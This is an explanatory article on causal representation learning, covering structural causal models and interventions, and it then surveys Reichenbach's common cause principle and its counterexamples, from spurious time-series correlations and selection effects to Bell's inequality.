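# Causal representation learning: common causes, independent mechanisms and the case for encoding causal structure

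## Causal models, interventions and learned representations

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to identify variables that cause one another, and the mechanisms that link them, from raw data such as pixels or sensor readings. It draws on two fields that developed separately. Machine learning extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data. The study of causal models, rooted in economics, statistics and epidemiology, is about what happens when someone acts on a system. Most causal work starts from variables that someone has already chosen, such as a patient's blood pressure or a country's income. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) argued in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that finding such variables in low-level data is a central problem for both fields.

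Storks and births are a common illustration of the difference between the two kinds of knowledge. Countries with more storks tend to have more births. Matthews, whose 1990 figures the website Priceonomics charted, found a correlation of 0.62 between the two. If they were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about once in 125 tries. A country's stork count therefore helps predict its births, but the prediction stops being reliable when somebody changes the number of storks. If a government released ten thousand storks, the predicted number of births would rise without any change in the actual number.

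Country size probably explains the correlation between storks and births, because a large country has room for more storks and more people. If so, the correlation should vanish among countries of the same size. In the usual terminology, size "screens off" storks from births.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model makes this kind of explanation exact. It is a set of variables $X_1, \ldots, X_n$, together with a rule that computes each one from its direct causes and a noise term of its own:

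$$X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i), \qquad i = 1, \ldots, n$$

Here $PA_i$ (for "parents") stands for the direct causes of $X_i$, $f_i$ is a fixed function, and $U_i$ is a random noise term representing whatever the model leaves out. The sign := means assignment, as in a computer program. The right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so the rule can't be reversed like an ordinary equation. The noise terms are independent. If two of them were correlated, something outside the model would presumably be influencing both, and the model would be missing a variable. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the model's graph, which usually has no loops.

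For the storks, let $Z$ be a country's size, $X$ its storks and $Y$ its births:

$$Z := U_Z, \qquad X := aZ + U_X, \qquad Y := bZ + U_Y$$

Neither storks nor births appears in the rule for the other, but the two still vary together, with covariance $ab\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)$, because both depend on size.

An intervention is an outside change to one or more of these rules. A perfect intervention replaces a rule with a constant, $X := x$, which cuts the variable off from its causes and removes every arrow into $X$ from the graph. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation $do(X := x)$ for it. A soft intervention only changes how the variable responds to its causes. For example, a hunting ban that lets more storks survive per square kilometre raises $a$, but large countries still have more storks than small ones. Either kind of intervention on storks leaves the rule for births unchanged.

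Seeing a stork count and setting one therefore call for different calculations:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid z)$$

$$P(y \mid do(X := x)) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(y \mid z)$$

A high stork count is evidence that the country is large, so the first sum puts more weight on large values of $z$. If someone sets the count by releasing storks, it is not evidence of size, so the second sum keeps the ordinary weights. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) define $X$ as having a causal effect on $Y$ if setting $X$ to two different values can give two different distributions of $Y$. The second sum does not depend on $x$, so by this definition storks have no causal effect on births.

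In their own example, two genes show the same strong correlation with a trait of an organism. Gene A is a cause of the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it. The genes are equally good for predicting the trait in organisms that nobody has tampered with. But knocking out gene A, which sets its activity to zero, reduces the trait, while knocking out gene B has no effect on it. Without further assumptions, an experimenter cannot tell which case holds from passive data on one gene and the trait, however much data there is. A causal model distinguishes the two cases, so it contains information that the probability distribution does not.

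### Two ways to write the same distribution

Probability theory allows many ways of splitting a joint distribution into a product. One of them follows the causal graph:

$$P(X_1, \ldots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid PA_i)$$

This is the causal factorization. Each factor is a mechanism, the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. The product is correct whenever the noise terms are independent, and it amounts to the causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect. Another factorization simply takes the variables in some order and conditions each on all those after it:

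$$P(X_1, \ldots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid X_{i+1}, \ldots, X_n)$$

Both products give the same probabilities. Schölkopf and colleagues call the second kind "entangled", and the reason only becomes visible when something changes.

At weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, altitude $A$ affects average annual temperature $T$, but heating a town would not change its altitude. The causal factorization is therefore $P(A)\,P(T \mid A)$, and the entangled one is $P(T)\,P(A \mid T)$. The two countries have their stations at different altitudes, so $P(A)$ differs between them. $P(T \mid A)$ depends on the physics of air, which is the same in both countries.

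Measurements fit this fairly well. *Decreases in temperature with altitude*, from the Swiss weather service MeteoSwiss, gives an average drop of 0.65°C per 100 metres of height. For the Austrian side, *Temperatures in the Life Zones of the Tyrolean Alps* (Larcher and Wagner, 2010) reports 0.59°C per 100 metres between 1,950 and 2,850 metres, but only 0.46°C over the upper part of that range, from 2,247 metres, so the rate also varies within one region. It depends on humidity too, and very dry air can cool by almost 1°C per 100 metres. So $P(T \mid A)$ carries over approximately, and how well depends on what differs between the places besides altitude.

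$P(A \mid T)$ has no such physics behind it and can differ between countries, as an example with invented numbers shows. Stations are either low or high, and a station is cold if its annual average is below 5°C. In both countries, 10% of low stations and 80% of high stations are cold, but 20% of stations are high in the first country and 60% in the second. Then 24% of the first country's stations are cold ($0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1$), and a cold station there is high with probability $0.16/0.24$, or 67%. In the second country, 52% of stations are cold, and that probability is $0.48/0.52$, or 92%.

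Only the share of high stations changed. In the causal factorization, this changes one factor, $P(A)$, and leaves $P(T \mid A)$ the same. In the entangled factorization, both factors change, and anyone who reused $P(A \mid T)$ from the first country would estimate a probability of 67% when it is really 92%. The principle of independent causal mechanisms is the further assumption that real mechanisms change one at a time like this, which the algebra does not guarantee.

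### Distribution shift and environments

Most machine learning theory assumes that every data point, in training and in use, is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A distribution shift occurs when the distribution in use differs from the one in training. Even a blurrier camera can cause one. A vision system that reliably recognizes cows in pastures may miss a cow on a beach, because cows seldom appeared on beaches in the training pictures. Schölkopf and colleagues also cite a detector for diabetic eye disease whose accuracy fell because of socio-economic conditions in clinics in Thailand.

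In causal terms, a shift is a change to one or more mechanisms, whether or not anybody intended it. Environments, which machine learning papers often call "domains", are settings in which people collect data on the same variables, with some mechanisms changed and others shared. Austria and Switzerland are two such environments. Only data from more than one environment can show which mechanisms stay the same when the setting changes.

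### Four levels of model

How much a model can be used for depends on how much of the system it describes. Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish four levels, here from the most superficial to the most detailed:

| Model | Predict while conditions stay the same | Predict after a shift or intervention | Answer counterfactual questions | Give physical insight | Learnable from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
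| Statistical | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Causal graphical | yes | yes | no | uncertain | uncertain |
| Structural causal | yes | yes | yes | uncertain | uncertain |
| Physical | yes | yes | yes | yes | uncertain |

Different questions about heart disease require different kinds of model. A statistical model is enough to estimate the probability of heart failure from a patient's blood pressure and other measurements. Predicting how that probability would change if a doctor persuaded the patient to exercise means predicting the effect of an intervention. This requires at least a causal graphical model, which consists of a causal graph and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. If the patient did suffer heart failure, whether that patient would have avoided it by starting to exercise a year earlier is a counterfactual question. Answering it requires a structural causal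 model because the answer depends on the noise terms.

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give an example in which $X := U_X$ and $Y := 3X + U_Y$, with both noise terms drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If we observe $X = 2$ and $Y = 6.5$, we can calculate what $Y$ would have been if $X had been 1. The observed values imply $U_Y = 0.5$, since $6.5 = 3 \times 2 + 0.5$. Keeping that noise value and setting $X$ to 1 gives $Y = 3.5$ exactly. Intervening to set $X$ to 1 in a new case, with nothing observed, gives only a distribution for $Y$, with mean 3 and variance 1.

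Physical models, at the bottom of the table, are typically sets of differential equations $dx/dt = f(x)$, which give the state of a system a moment from now in terms of its present state. A physicist can read the causal structure off these equations if they describe the real mechanisms, but it usually takes an expert to write them down. Statistical models are popular because a computer can fit one with little help, given enough data. Causal models are an attempt to get some of the benefits of physical models with an amount of expert help closer to what statistical models need. The "uncertain" entries in the last column show where that attempt could fail.

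### Learned representations

In all of these examples, the variables were given in advance. A photograph, by contrast, consists of a few million pixel values, with no variable for "cow" or "beach", and setting one pixel to a constant is not a useful intervention.

Modern machine learning systems compute their own variables. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*. An encoder, normally a neural network, turns the input into a list of numbers called the learned representation. A second network uses those numbers to carry out a task, such as naming the object in a picture, reconstructing the picture, or filling in a part that the experimenter has hidden. Training adjusts both networks until the errors are small.

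Ordinary training favours representations that are useful for the task on the training data. It doesn't explicitly require separate numbers for the cow and the grass, or require those numbers to change appropriately if somebody moved the cow. If a green background helps to predict "cow", a representation that blends the cow with the background does as well as one that separates them, at least until the model is tested on the picture of a cow on a beach.

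### The problem of causal representation learning

The formal problem starts from the assumption that a small number of causal variables $S_1, \ldots, S_n$ lie behind the raw data:

$$X = G(S_1, \ldots, S_n)$$

$X$ is the observation, for instance all the pixels of an image. The variables $S_i$ are latent (unmeasured) and follow a structural causal model. The mixing function $G$ maps their values to $X$. The learner observes only $X$ and has to recover the variables, their causal graph and the mechanisms without knowing $G$.

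Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a scene in which a finger moves and a cube falls. Two causal variables change, the positions of the finger and the cube, and the cube's position changes because the finger's does. Many pixels change at once in the image, and no single pixel is a natural candidate for the cause.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) studies a recent version of the problem. It assumes that $G$ is smooth and invertible, so the observation loses no information about the causal variables. The data come from several environments, which share one unknown graph but may have different mechanisms. The goal is to recover the variables and the graph "up to minor indeterminacies". Some ambiguity is unavoidable because the data do not determine, for example, how the variables should be numbered or in what units they should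 be measured. The question of identifiability is whether all the remaining ambiguity is this harmless.

In causal discovery, the variables are known and the task is to find the causal relations among them. Given a table of altitudes and temperatures, for example, a method must determine which causes which. Causal representation learning includes this task, but the variables are not given. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) states that a method must both invert the unknown transformation to recover the latent variables and learn the causal graph among them.

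The other closely related field is disentanglement, which also looks for meaningful variables behind raw data. In its standard form, which *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) summarizes, the variables have to be statistically independent, which is the special case of a causal graph with no arrows. This assumption fails in many everyday situations. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of forks and knives, which often appear on a table together but are separate objects that a person can pick up independently. A method that requires independent coordinates cannot assign one to the fork and another to the knife, because the two would be correlated.

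*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) uses a looser definition of disentanglement, which requires only that features in different coordinates do not causally affect each other. Forks and knives meet this requirement because neither causes the other, but altitude and temperature still do not, because altitude affects temperature. Causal representation learning allows both pairs and tries to recover the direction of causation between altitude and temperature.

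This is a lot to ask of a learning system, and the benefit is not obvious. Gene B predicts the trait as well as gene A does as long as nobody intervenes, and a representation full of such correlates may work well for years. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Schölkopf works, says the extra structure would help with planning, predicting the effects of interventions, and coping with data unlike the training data. Theory and experiment can test each of these claimed benefits, which together raise the question of whether, and why, a learned representation should encode causal structure.

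## The common cause principle and its counterexamples

A learning system that only observes data can measure correlations but not causes, so it needs an assumption that connects the two. The best known is the common cause principle, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's posthumous book *The Direction of Time* (1956). According to this principle, if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that screens them off from each other. Country size, for example, screens off the number of storks from the number of births. The principle lets us infer a cause from a correlation alone, even when that cause is missing from the data, so it is important to know where it fails.

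### Reichenbach's conditions

Suppose that events $A$ and $B$ occur together more often than independent events would, $p(A \cap B) > p(A)\,p(B)$. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out, either one of them causes the other, or some earlier event $C$ causes both and meets four conditions:

$$p(A \cap B \mid C) = p(A \mid C)\,p(B \mid C)$$

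$$p(A \cap B \mid \bar{C}) = p(A \mid \bar{C})\,p(B \mid \bar{C})$$

$$p(A \mid C) > p(A \mid \bar{C})$$

$$p(B \mid C) > p(B \mid \bar{C})$$

Here $\bar{C}$ means that $C$ does not happen. The equations are the screening-off conditions, which mean that once we know whether $C$ happened, learning whether $A$ happened gives no further evidence about $B$. The inequalities mean that each event is more likely when $C$ happens than when it does not.

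Reichenbach's illustration is a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and the leading lady are seldom ill, but they tend to be ill on the same nights, because they usually eat together and sometimes share tainted food. In the encyclopedia's numbers, the food is tainted with probability $p(T) = 0.1$, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Each actor is therefore ill with probability $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.17$. Given the state of the food, the two illnesses are independent, so both actors are ill with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$ when the food is tainted and $0.1^2 = 0.01$ when it is not. Overall, both are ill with probability 0.073, compared with $0.17^2 = 0.0289$ if the illnesses were independent.

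The difference is 0.0441. Writing out $p(A \cap B)$ and $p(A)\,p(B)$ for any $C$ that screens off, and cancelling terms, gives a general formula for it:

$$p(A \cap B) - p(A)\,p(B) = p(C)\,[1 - p(C)]\,[p(A \mid C) - p(A \mid \bar{C})]\,[p(B \mid C) - p(B \mid \bar{C})]$$

For the actors this is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.0441$. The last two factors are the effects of the common cause on each event. Both are positive by the inequalities, so the four conditions imply the correlation they are supposed to explain, provided $C$ sometimes happens and sometimes doesn't.

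That proviso matters for the physicist Jean Perrin's argument for atoms, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon reconstructed as an inference to a common cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, this is a mistake because atoms are always present, so $1 - p(C)$ is zero and they can't produce a correlation in this sense.

The principle also does not justify conclusions about a single night. If both actors are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is $0.064/0.073$, about 88%, which leaves a 12% chance that it was fine. Weslake (2005), in *Common Causes and The Direction of Causation*, points out that Reichenbach can hardly have meant to rule out one-off chance coincidences, although his informal wording suggests that he did: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause".

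Screening off is also weaker evidence of a common cause than it may appear. Weslake adapts Reichenbach's example of two geysers that spout irregularly but nearly always together, adding an enthusiast who ticks a notebook whenever both spout. The tick meets all four conditions, but it comes after the spouts and causes neither. The common cause is the water pressure in a shared reservoir. *The Principle of Common Cause and Indeterminism* (San Pedro and Suárez, 2008) therefore splits the principle into two claims: a postulate that correlated events without a direct causal link have a common cause, and a criterion that such causes meet the four conditions. Most of the counterexamples below challenge only one of these claims.

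### Several causes and many-valued variables

As stated, the principle allows for only one common cause, which either happens or doesn't. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, the philosopher Frank Arntzenius shows why this is too narrow. Harry and Johnny, who don't know each other, both normally take the 8 a.m. train from New York to Washington. Both dislike full trains and like dining cars, so their choices are correlated, but no single event screens off one choice from the other.

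For example, suppose the train is full half the time and lacks a dining car half the time, independently. Each man waits for the next train with probability 0.1 if neither problem occurs, 0.5 if one does, and 0.9 if both do. When the train is full, each waits with probability 0.7, and both wait with probability 0.53, which is more than $0.7^2 = 0.49$. Their choices are still correlated because both depend on whether there is a dining car. Only conditioning on both facts removes the correlation.

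The general version therefore uses variables and sets of causes. If $P(x, y) \neq P(x)\,P(y)$ for some values of $X$ and $Y$, and neither variable causes the other, then there are variables $Z_1, \ldots, Z_m$, each a cause of both, such that

$$P(x, y \mid z_1, \ldots, z_m) = P(x \mid z_1, \ldots, z_m)\,P(y \mid z_1, \ldots, z_m)$$

for all values. Correlation here means any statistical dependence, including kinds that the usual correlation coefficient misses. The causes also have to come in full detail. If country size screens off storks from births, a column that records only "large" or "small" generally won't, because size still varies within each group and still moves both quantities.

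### Deriving the principle from the causal Markov condition

This general version follows from the causal Markov condition, which makes each variable independent, given its direct causes, of everything it doesn't affect. The derivation uses paths in the causal graph, which are chains of arrows that join two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on a path is a collider if the arrows on both sides point into it, as with $Y$ in $X \rightarrow Y \leftarrow Z$. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor anything it affects. Under the Markov condition, two variables are independent given any set that blocks every path between them.

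Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are correlated but neither causes the other. Without conditioning, only colliders block paths, so at least one path between $X$ and $Y$ has no collider. If all the arrows on that path pointed the same way, $X$ or $Y$ would cause the other. The arrows must therefore point outwards from some variable in the middle, which is a common cause of $X$ and $Y$.

It remains to show that the set of all common causes screens $X$ off from $Y$. Any path without a collider contains a common cause, and conditioning on it blocks the path. But conditioning can also open a path that has colliders. Let $K$ be the first collider after $X$ on such a path. Then $K$ is a common cause or affects one, so it affects both $X$ and $Y$. The arrows between $X$ and $K$ can't all point towards $K$, since $X$ would then cause $Y through $K$. So some variable between them on the path causes both $X$ and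 $K$. Since $K$ affects $Y$, this variable is a common cause of $X$ and $Y$, and conditioning on it blocks the path.

One reason to believe the Markov condition is a theorem that Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma published in 1991. By this theorem, the condition holds in a structural causal model if the graph has no loops and the noise terms are independent. Every variable that $X_i$ doesn't affect is a function of noise terms other than $U_i$, the noise term of $X_i$. Once the direct causes of $X_i$ are fixed, only $U_i$ can still change $X_i$, and those other variables contain no information about $U_i$.

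The theorem leaves open whether the noise terms are independent. Researchers usually assume that they are if the model has causal sufficiency, meaning that it omits no direct common cause of two of its variables. In such a model, no noise term causes another, and no two share a cause. But inferring from this that the noise terms are uncorrelated already assumes the common cause principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the Markov condition can't justify the principle, because both rest on comparable assumptions.

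In *Bread prices and sea levels*, Hoffmann-Kolss (2024) raises a problem for causal sufficiency by asking what it means for an omitted variable to be a "direct" cause. Directness is relative to a set of variables. If that set is the model's own, an omitted variable can't be a direct cause of anything, so every model counts as causally sufficient. If it is a larger set, that set must be causally sufficient too, which starts a regress. Taking direct common causes as primitive would stop the regress, but she prefers to ask whether the causal relations in a model would still hold if more variables were added.

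Arntzenius offers an argument from physics that avoids the same circularity. If microscopic conditions are chaotic, the microscopic states of two separate regions are independent given their large-scale states. The two actors' bodies are in different places, so the factors that determine whether one resists the bad food are independent of those that determine whether the other does. On this account, the principle is an approximate consequence of statistical mechanics and should fail where that independence fails.

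### Faithfulness and Markov equivalence

The Markov condition implies independences but not dependences, so inferring a graph from data also requires an assumption about when variables are dependent. Faithfulness is the assumption that a distribution contains no independences except those that the Markov condition implies. Papineau (2025) describes causal inference as depending on two "bridge principles", one from correlation to causal connection and the other from the absence of correlation to the absence of causal connection. Faithfulness supplies the second principle.

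A variable can affect another and still be statistically independent of it if its influences cancel. Let $M := 2X + U_M$ and $Y := M - 2X + U_Y$. The variable $X$ affects $Y$ both directly and through $M$, but the two influences add up to zero, so $X$ and $Y$ are independent in the data. Such exact cancellation requires a coincidence, unless something in the system maintains it, as a thermostat does.

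Even with both assumptions, the direction of causation can remain open. A chain $X \rightarrow Y \rightarrow Z$, its reversal $X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow Z$ and a fork $X \leftarrow Y \rightarrow Z$ all make $X$ and $Z$ correlated overall and independent given $Y$. Bayes' rule turns the chain's factorization into the fork's:

$$P(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,P(z \mid y) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)\,P(z \mid y)$$

Two graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. Every distribution that fits one also fits the other, so more data of the same kind will not separate them. In the collider $X \rightarrow Y \leftarrow Z$, $X$ and $Z$ are independent overall and become dependent given $Y$. No other graph on these three variables implies just that pattern, and standard discovery methods such as the PC algorithm look for it. Reichenbach had hoped to define the direction of causation using forks,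 but according to the encyclopedia, he would have done better with colliders.

### Processes with joint products

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a chemical factory whose process is genuinely random. Once started, it produces the desired chemical with probability 0.8, and it releases a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical. Neither product causes the other. Starting the process is their common cause, but it does not screen them off from each other, because given that the process has started, the two occur together with probability 0.8 rather than $0.8^2 = 0.64$.

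Clark Glymour objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that no such factory exists. The strength of this objection depends on what kind of claim the principle makes. A clearly conceivable exception refutes the principle if it is supposed to be true by the meaning of "cause", but if it is a generalization about the actual world, only a real factory could refute it. In a real factory, an intermediate event, the reaction taking place, would presumably determine whether both products appear and therefore screen them off from each other. *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation* (2020) instead adds to the model a special non-causal dependence that begins once the common cause occurs.

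Conservation laws produce the same structure without a fictional device. Imagine that a 2 kg brick falls on a hard ridge and breaks in two at a point that nothing earlier determines. One piece weighs 1.2 kg if and only if the other weighs 0.8 kg. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, which San Pedro and Suárez work through, an atom emits two particles at random angles, but one angle determines the other because momentum is conserved.

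The same arithmetic applies to all these cases. If $A$ and $B$ always occur together, and each has probability $r$ given $C$, then both occur with probability $r$ given $C$. For $C$ to screen off the correlation, this probability must equal the product of the separate probabilities, $r^2$, so $r$ must be 0 or 1. Only a cause that determines the outcome can therefore screen off a perfect correlation, and a chancy process has no such cause by definition.

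San Pedro and Suárez keep the postulate that there is a common cause but drop the criterion that it must screen off its effects from each other. *Interactive Causes* (2022) similarly revises the theory of causal graphs to allow common causes that leave their effects correlated. The counterexamples matter little in practice because classical physics doesn't combine fundamental chance with conservation laws, though quantum mechanics does, at least on interpretations in which measurement makes a system jump at random into one state.

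### Overlapping events and logically related variables

When a dart is thrown at random at a board with a small circle inside a larger one, landing in the small circle ($A$) entails landing in the large one ($B$), so $p(A \cap B) = p(A)$, which is greater than $p(A)\,p(B)$. The throw causes both events but doesn't screen them off from each other. The natural reply is that the principle applies only to distinct events, and these are not distinct. Arntzenius (1993), in *The Common Cause Principle*, gives the example of a particle bouncing around in a box. Its presence in the left half is perfectly anti-correlated with its presence in the right half, and nobody would look for a cause of that correlation.

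The difficulty is defining "distinct". If two regions overlap almost completely but neither contains the other, the same reply seems right. But any two correlated events look like this in a diagram where area stands for probability, so ruling out overlap in that general sense would rule out every correlation.

Dependence can appear or disappear with the choice of variables. Arntzenius considers two independent quantities $A$ and $B$, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and defines $D = A + B$ and $E = A - B$. If $D$ is 2 or −2, then $E$ must be 0, and vice versa, so $D$ and $E$ are strongly dependent, although their correlation coefficient is zero. Algebra alone gives no reason to prefer either pair, because $A$ and $B$ can also be defined in terms of $D$ and $E$, as $A = \tfrac{1}{2}(D + E)$ and $B = \tfrac{1}{2}(D - E)$. Preferring $A$ and $B$ requires another reason, for instance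 that separate physical processes produce them.

Causal modellers usually handle plain cases with a rule about which variables may appear in the same model. Hoffmann-Kolss requires that every combination of the variables' values be possible under the laws of nature. A model of storms may include the air pressures at two times, or the difference between those pressures, but not all three, because the two pressures determine the difference. She notes that this rule conflicts with causal sufficiency, which would require the model to include all three as common causes of the storm and the barometer's fall.

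### Systems whose parts move together

Aeroplanes need longer to take off on days when washing near the airport dries slowly. Humidity explains this only because the humidity at the runway is correlated with the humidity over the washing lines. Neither humidity causes the other, and according to Arntzenius, no earlier local quantity screens them off from each other. Air in rough equilibrium has similar humidity in neighbouring places. A leaderless flock of birds is a similar case. Each bird reacts to predators and insects while staying close to its neighbours, and the flock turns together.

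Many interactions between the parts cause these correlations, but no manageable list of earlier facts would make the parts independent. Arntzenius thinks this is why people treat such things as single systems and don't ask for a common cause of the correlation between the two ends of a rigid rod. Treating them this way saves the principle, but makes it depend on how one divides the world into objects.

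### Venetian sea levels and British bread prices

*Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001) defends Elliott Sober's counterexample against earlier critics. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen over the past few centuries for separate reasons, so years with higher sea levels tend to have more expensive bread. The counterexample doesn't depend on chance or odd variables.

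San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reproduces Sober's illustrative data:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Both series are above their averages in years 5 to 8, so each is high half the time, and both are high together half the time. If they were independent, both would be high together a quarter of the time. Their correlation coefficient is 0.99.

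One reply is that this is not a correlation in the relevant sense. Draws from an urn reveal its proportions because they are independent and the urn stays the same. Successive years don't meet these conditions, so the frequencies don't estimate any fixed joint probability. San Pedro attributes a version of this reply to Kevin Hoover, who distinguishes associations in a sample from correlations in the probabilities behind it. Daniel Steel answers that mixing data from two periods, within each of which the variables are independent, gives a valid distribution in which they are dependent. San Pedro agrees with Steel that the correlation is genuine, and notes that the date screens it off, because in later years both quantities are high with probability 1. But he can't see how the date could be a cause, and suggests that a "purely formal" correlation like this needs no causal explanation. Reiss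 (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems with attempts to defuse the example and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences.

Arntzenius would apply the principle to the chances of moving from one value to the next. Given last year's bread price and sea level, this year's price is independent of this year's level. In practice this means comparing year-to-year changes. In Sober's table, the correlation coefficient for these changes is 0.47, all of it due to the one year in which the sea rose by 3 instead of 1.

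The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the urn defence could prove too much. An actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so Reichenbach's own troupe is a time series too. Statistical theory offers a way to separate the cases. A random walk moves by an independent random amount at each step, with no tendency to return. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) restates the known result that, as the record grows, the variance of the correlation coefficient of two independent random walks approaches 0.2405, a standard deviation of 0.49 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the two series instead keep returning to a fixed mean, the coefficient approaches zero. Illnesses pass, so a long enough record of the troupe does estimate a stable probability, but a record of price levels may not, because prices need not return to a fixed mean.

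More sophisticated measures of dependence don't help with random walks. Distance correlation ranges from 0 to 1 and, for a fixed pair of variables, is 0 only if they are independent. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, simulated 2,000 pairs of independent walks of 5,000 steps. The average distance correlation was 0.50, and 82% of the pairs exceeded 0.3. The average for the walks' individual steps was only 0.025. The usual permutation test, which shuffles one series and recomputes the statistic, rejects independence with probability tending to 1, because shuffling destroys the order in time that produced the resemblance.

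Rank correlations can also mislead when two series are independent random walks. In *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, Xie and Zhu (2026) find that Spearman's coefficient has a limiting standard deviation of 0.471. With 2,000 observations, the textbook test at the 5% level rejects independence when the coefficient is above 0.044, which is less than a tenth of that standard deviation.

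### Selecting the sample

Selection can create a correlation between unrelated variables. Suppose that 20% of applicants to a college are gifted at mathematics and 20% at sport, independently, and that the college admits everyone with at least one of these gifts, which is 36% of applicants. Among its students, 56% are gifted at mathematics and 56% at sport, but only 11% are gifted at both, compared with the 31% expected if the gifts were independent. Being good at mathematics is therefore positively correlated with being bad at sport among the students, and no common cause explains the correlation.

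The causal Markov condition predicts this. Admission is a common effect of the two gifts, so it is a collider, and a sample of students conditions on it. The principle holds for the applicants, and the error is to apply it to the students without accounting for their selection. This answer is complete in theory, but an analyst who has only the student records has no column for admission, because every student was admitted.

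### The quantum case

In one sense, the principle is irrefutable. Gábor Hofer-Szabó, Miklós Rédei and László Szabó proved that any classical probability model with finitely many correlations can be extended to a larger one that contains, for each correlation, an event meeting Reichenbach's four conditions. Since a hidden common cause is therefore always mathematically possible, a serious test has to restrict what the cause may be like. The physicist John Bell's argument (1964) does this with assumptions that are hard to reject.

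A source sends two particles to distant laboratories. In one, the experimenter measures spin along direction $a$ or $a'$, and in the other along $b$ or $b'$. Each result, $A$ or $B$, is 1 or −1. Let $\lambda$ be the complete state of the pair before measurement, including anything that physics has yet to discover. The argument needs three assumptions:

- **Locality:** given $\lambda$, the probability of a result doesn't depend on the direction chosen in the other laboratory.
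- **Free choice:** the distribution of $\lambda$ doesn't depend on which directions the experimenters choose.
- **Screening off:** given $\lambda$ and the directions, the two results are independent.

Together they imply

$$P(A, B \mid a, b) = \sum_\lambda P(\lambda)\,P(A \mid a, \lambda)\,P(B \mid b, \lambda)$$

Write $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{A}'$ for the average results along $a$ and $a'$ at a given $\lambda$, and $\bar{B}$ and $\bar{B}'$ for those along $b$ and $b'$. All four lie between −1 and 1. Let $E(a,b)$ be the average product of the two results, and combine four such averages:

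$$S = E(a,b) + E(a,b') + E(a',b) - E(a',b')$$

For a single $\lambda$, the contribution to $S$ is

$$\bar{A}\,(\bar{B} + \bar{B}') + \bar{A}'\,(\bar{B} - \bar{B}')$$

Its size is at most $|\bar{B} + \bar{B}'| + |\bar{B} - \bar{B}'|$, which equals twice the larger of $|\bar{B}|$ and $|\bar{B}'|$ and so can't exceed 2. Averaging over $\lambda$ can't raise this bound, so $|S| \leq 2$. John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published this version of Bell's inequality in 1969.

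For two particles in the singlet state, whose total spin is zero, quantum mechanics predicts $E(a,b) = -\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the directions. With $a$ at 0°, $a'$ at 90°, $b$ at 45° and $b'$ at −45°, three of the pairs are 45° apart and contribute $-1/\sqrt{2}$ each. The pair $a'$ and $b'$ is 135° apart, so its average is $+1/\sqrt{2}$, which is subtracted. This gives $S = -4/\sqrt{2}$, so $|S| = 2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$. Experiments have confirmed the quantum predictions, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

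Arntzenius gives up screening off rather than locality or free choice. He argues that without locality, a choice in one laboratory would influence a simultaneous result far away, which appears to violate special relativity. He also argues that if the experimenters' choices weren't free, the particles' initial states would have to match, by a sort of conspiracy, directions that the experimenters pick later. Superdeterminists accept this and give up free choice. Bohmian mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions, gives up locality. In that theory the distant setting affects the result, though nobody can use this to send a signal.

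Hofer-Szabó and colleagues question whether the screening-off condition in Bell's argument is Reichenbach's. Reichenbach asks for a common cause of each correlation, while Bell's argument uses a single $\lambda$ for all pairs of directions. Arntzenius finds it hard to see how the separate causes could exist without combining into one $\lambda$. Weak versions of the other assumptions allow explanations with separate causes, but strong versions rule them out too. Because the strong versions concern hypothetical hidden events, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that the experiments are strictly empirical evidence against the principle.

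Causal models that give up locality also violate faithfulness. Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens (2015) showed that this is true of any classical causal model of these correlations. If the setting in one laboratory influences the result in the other, the influence has to cancel out exactly in the statistics, since the experimenters can't signal to each other.

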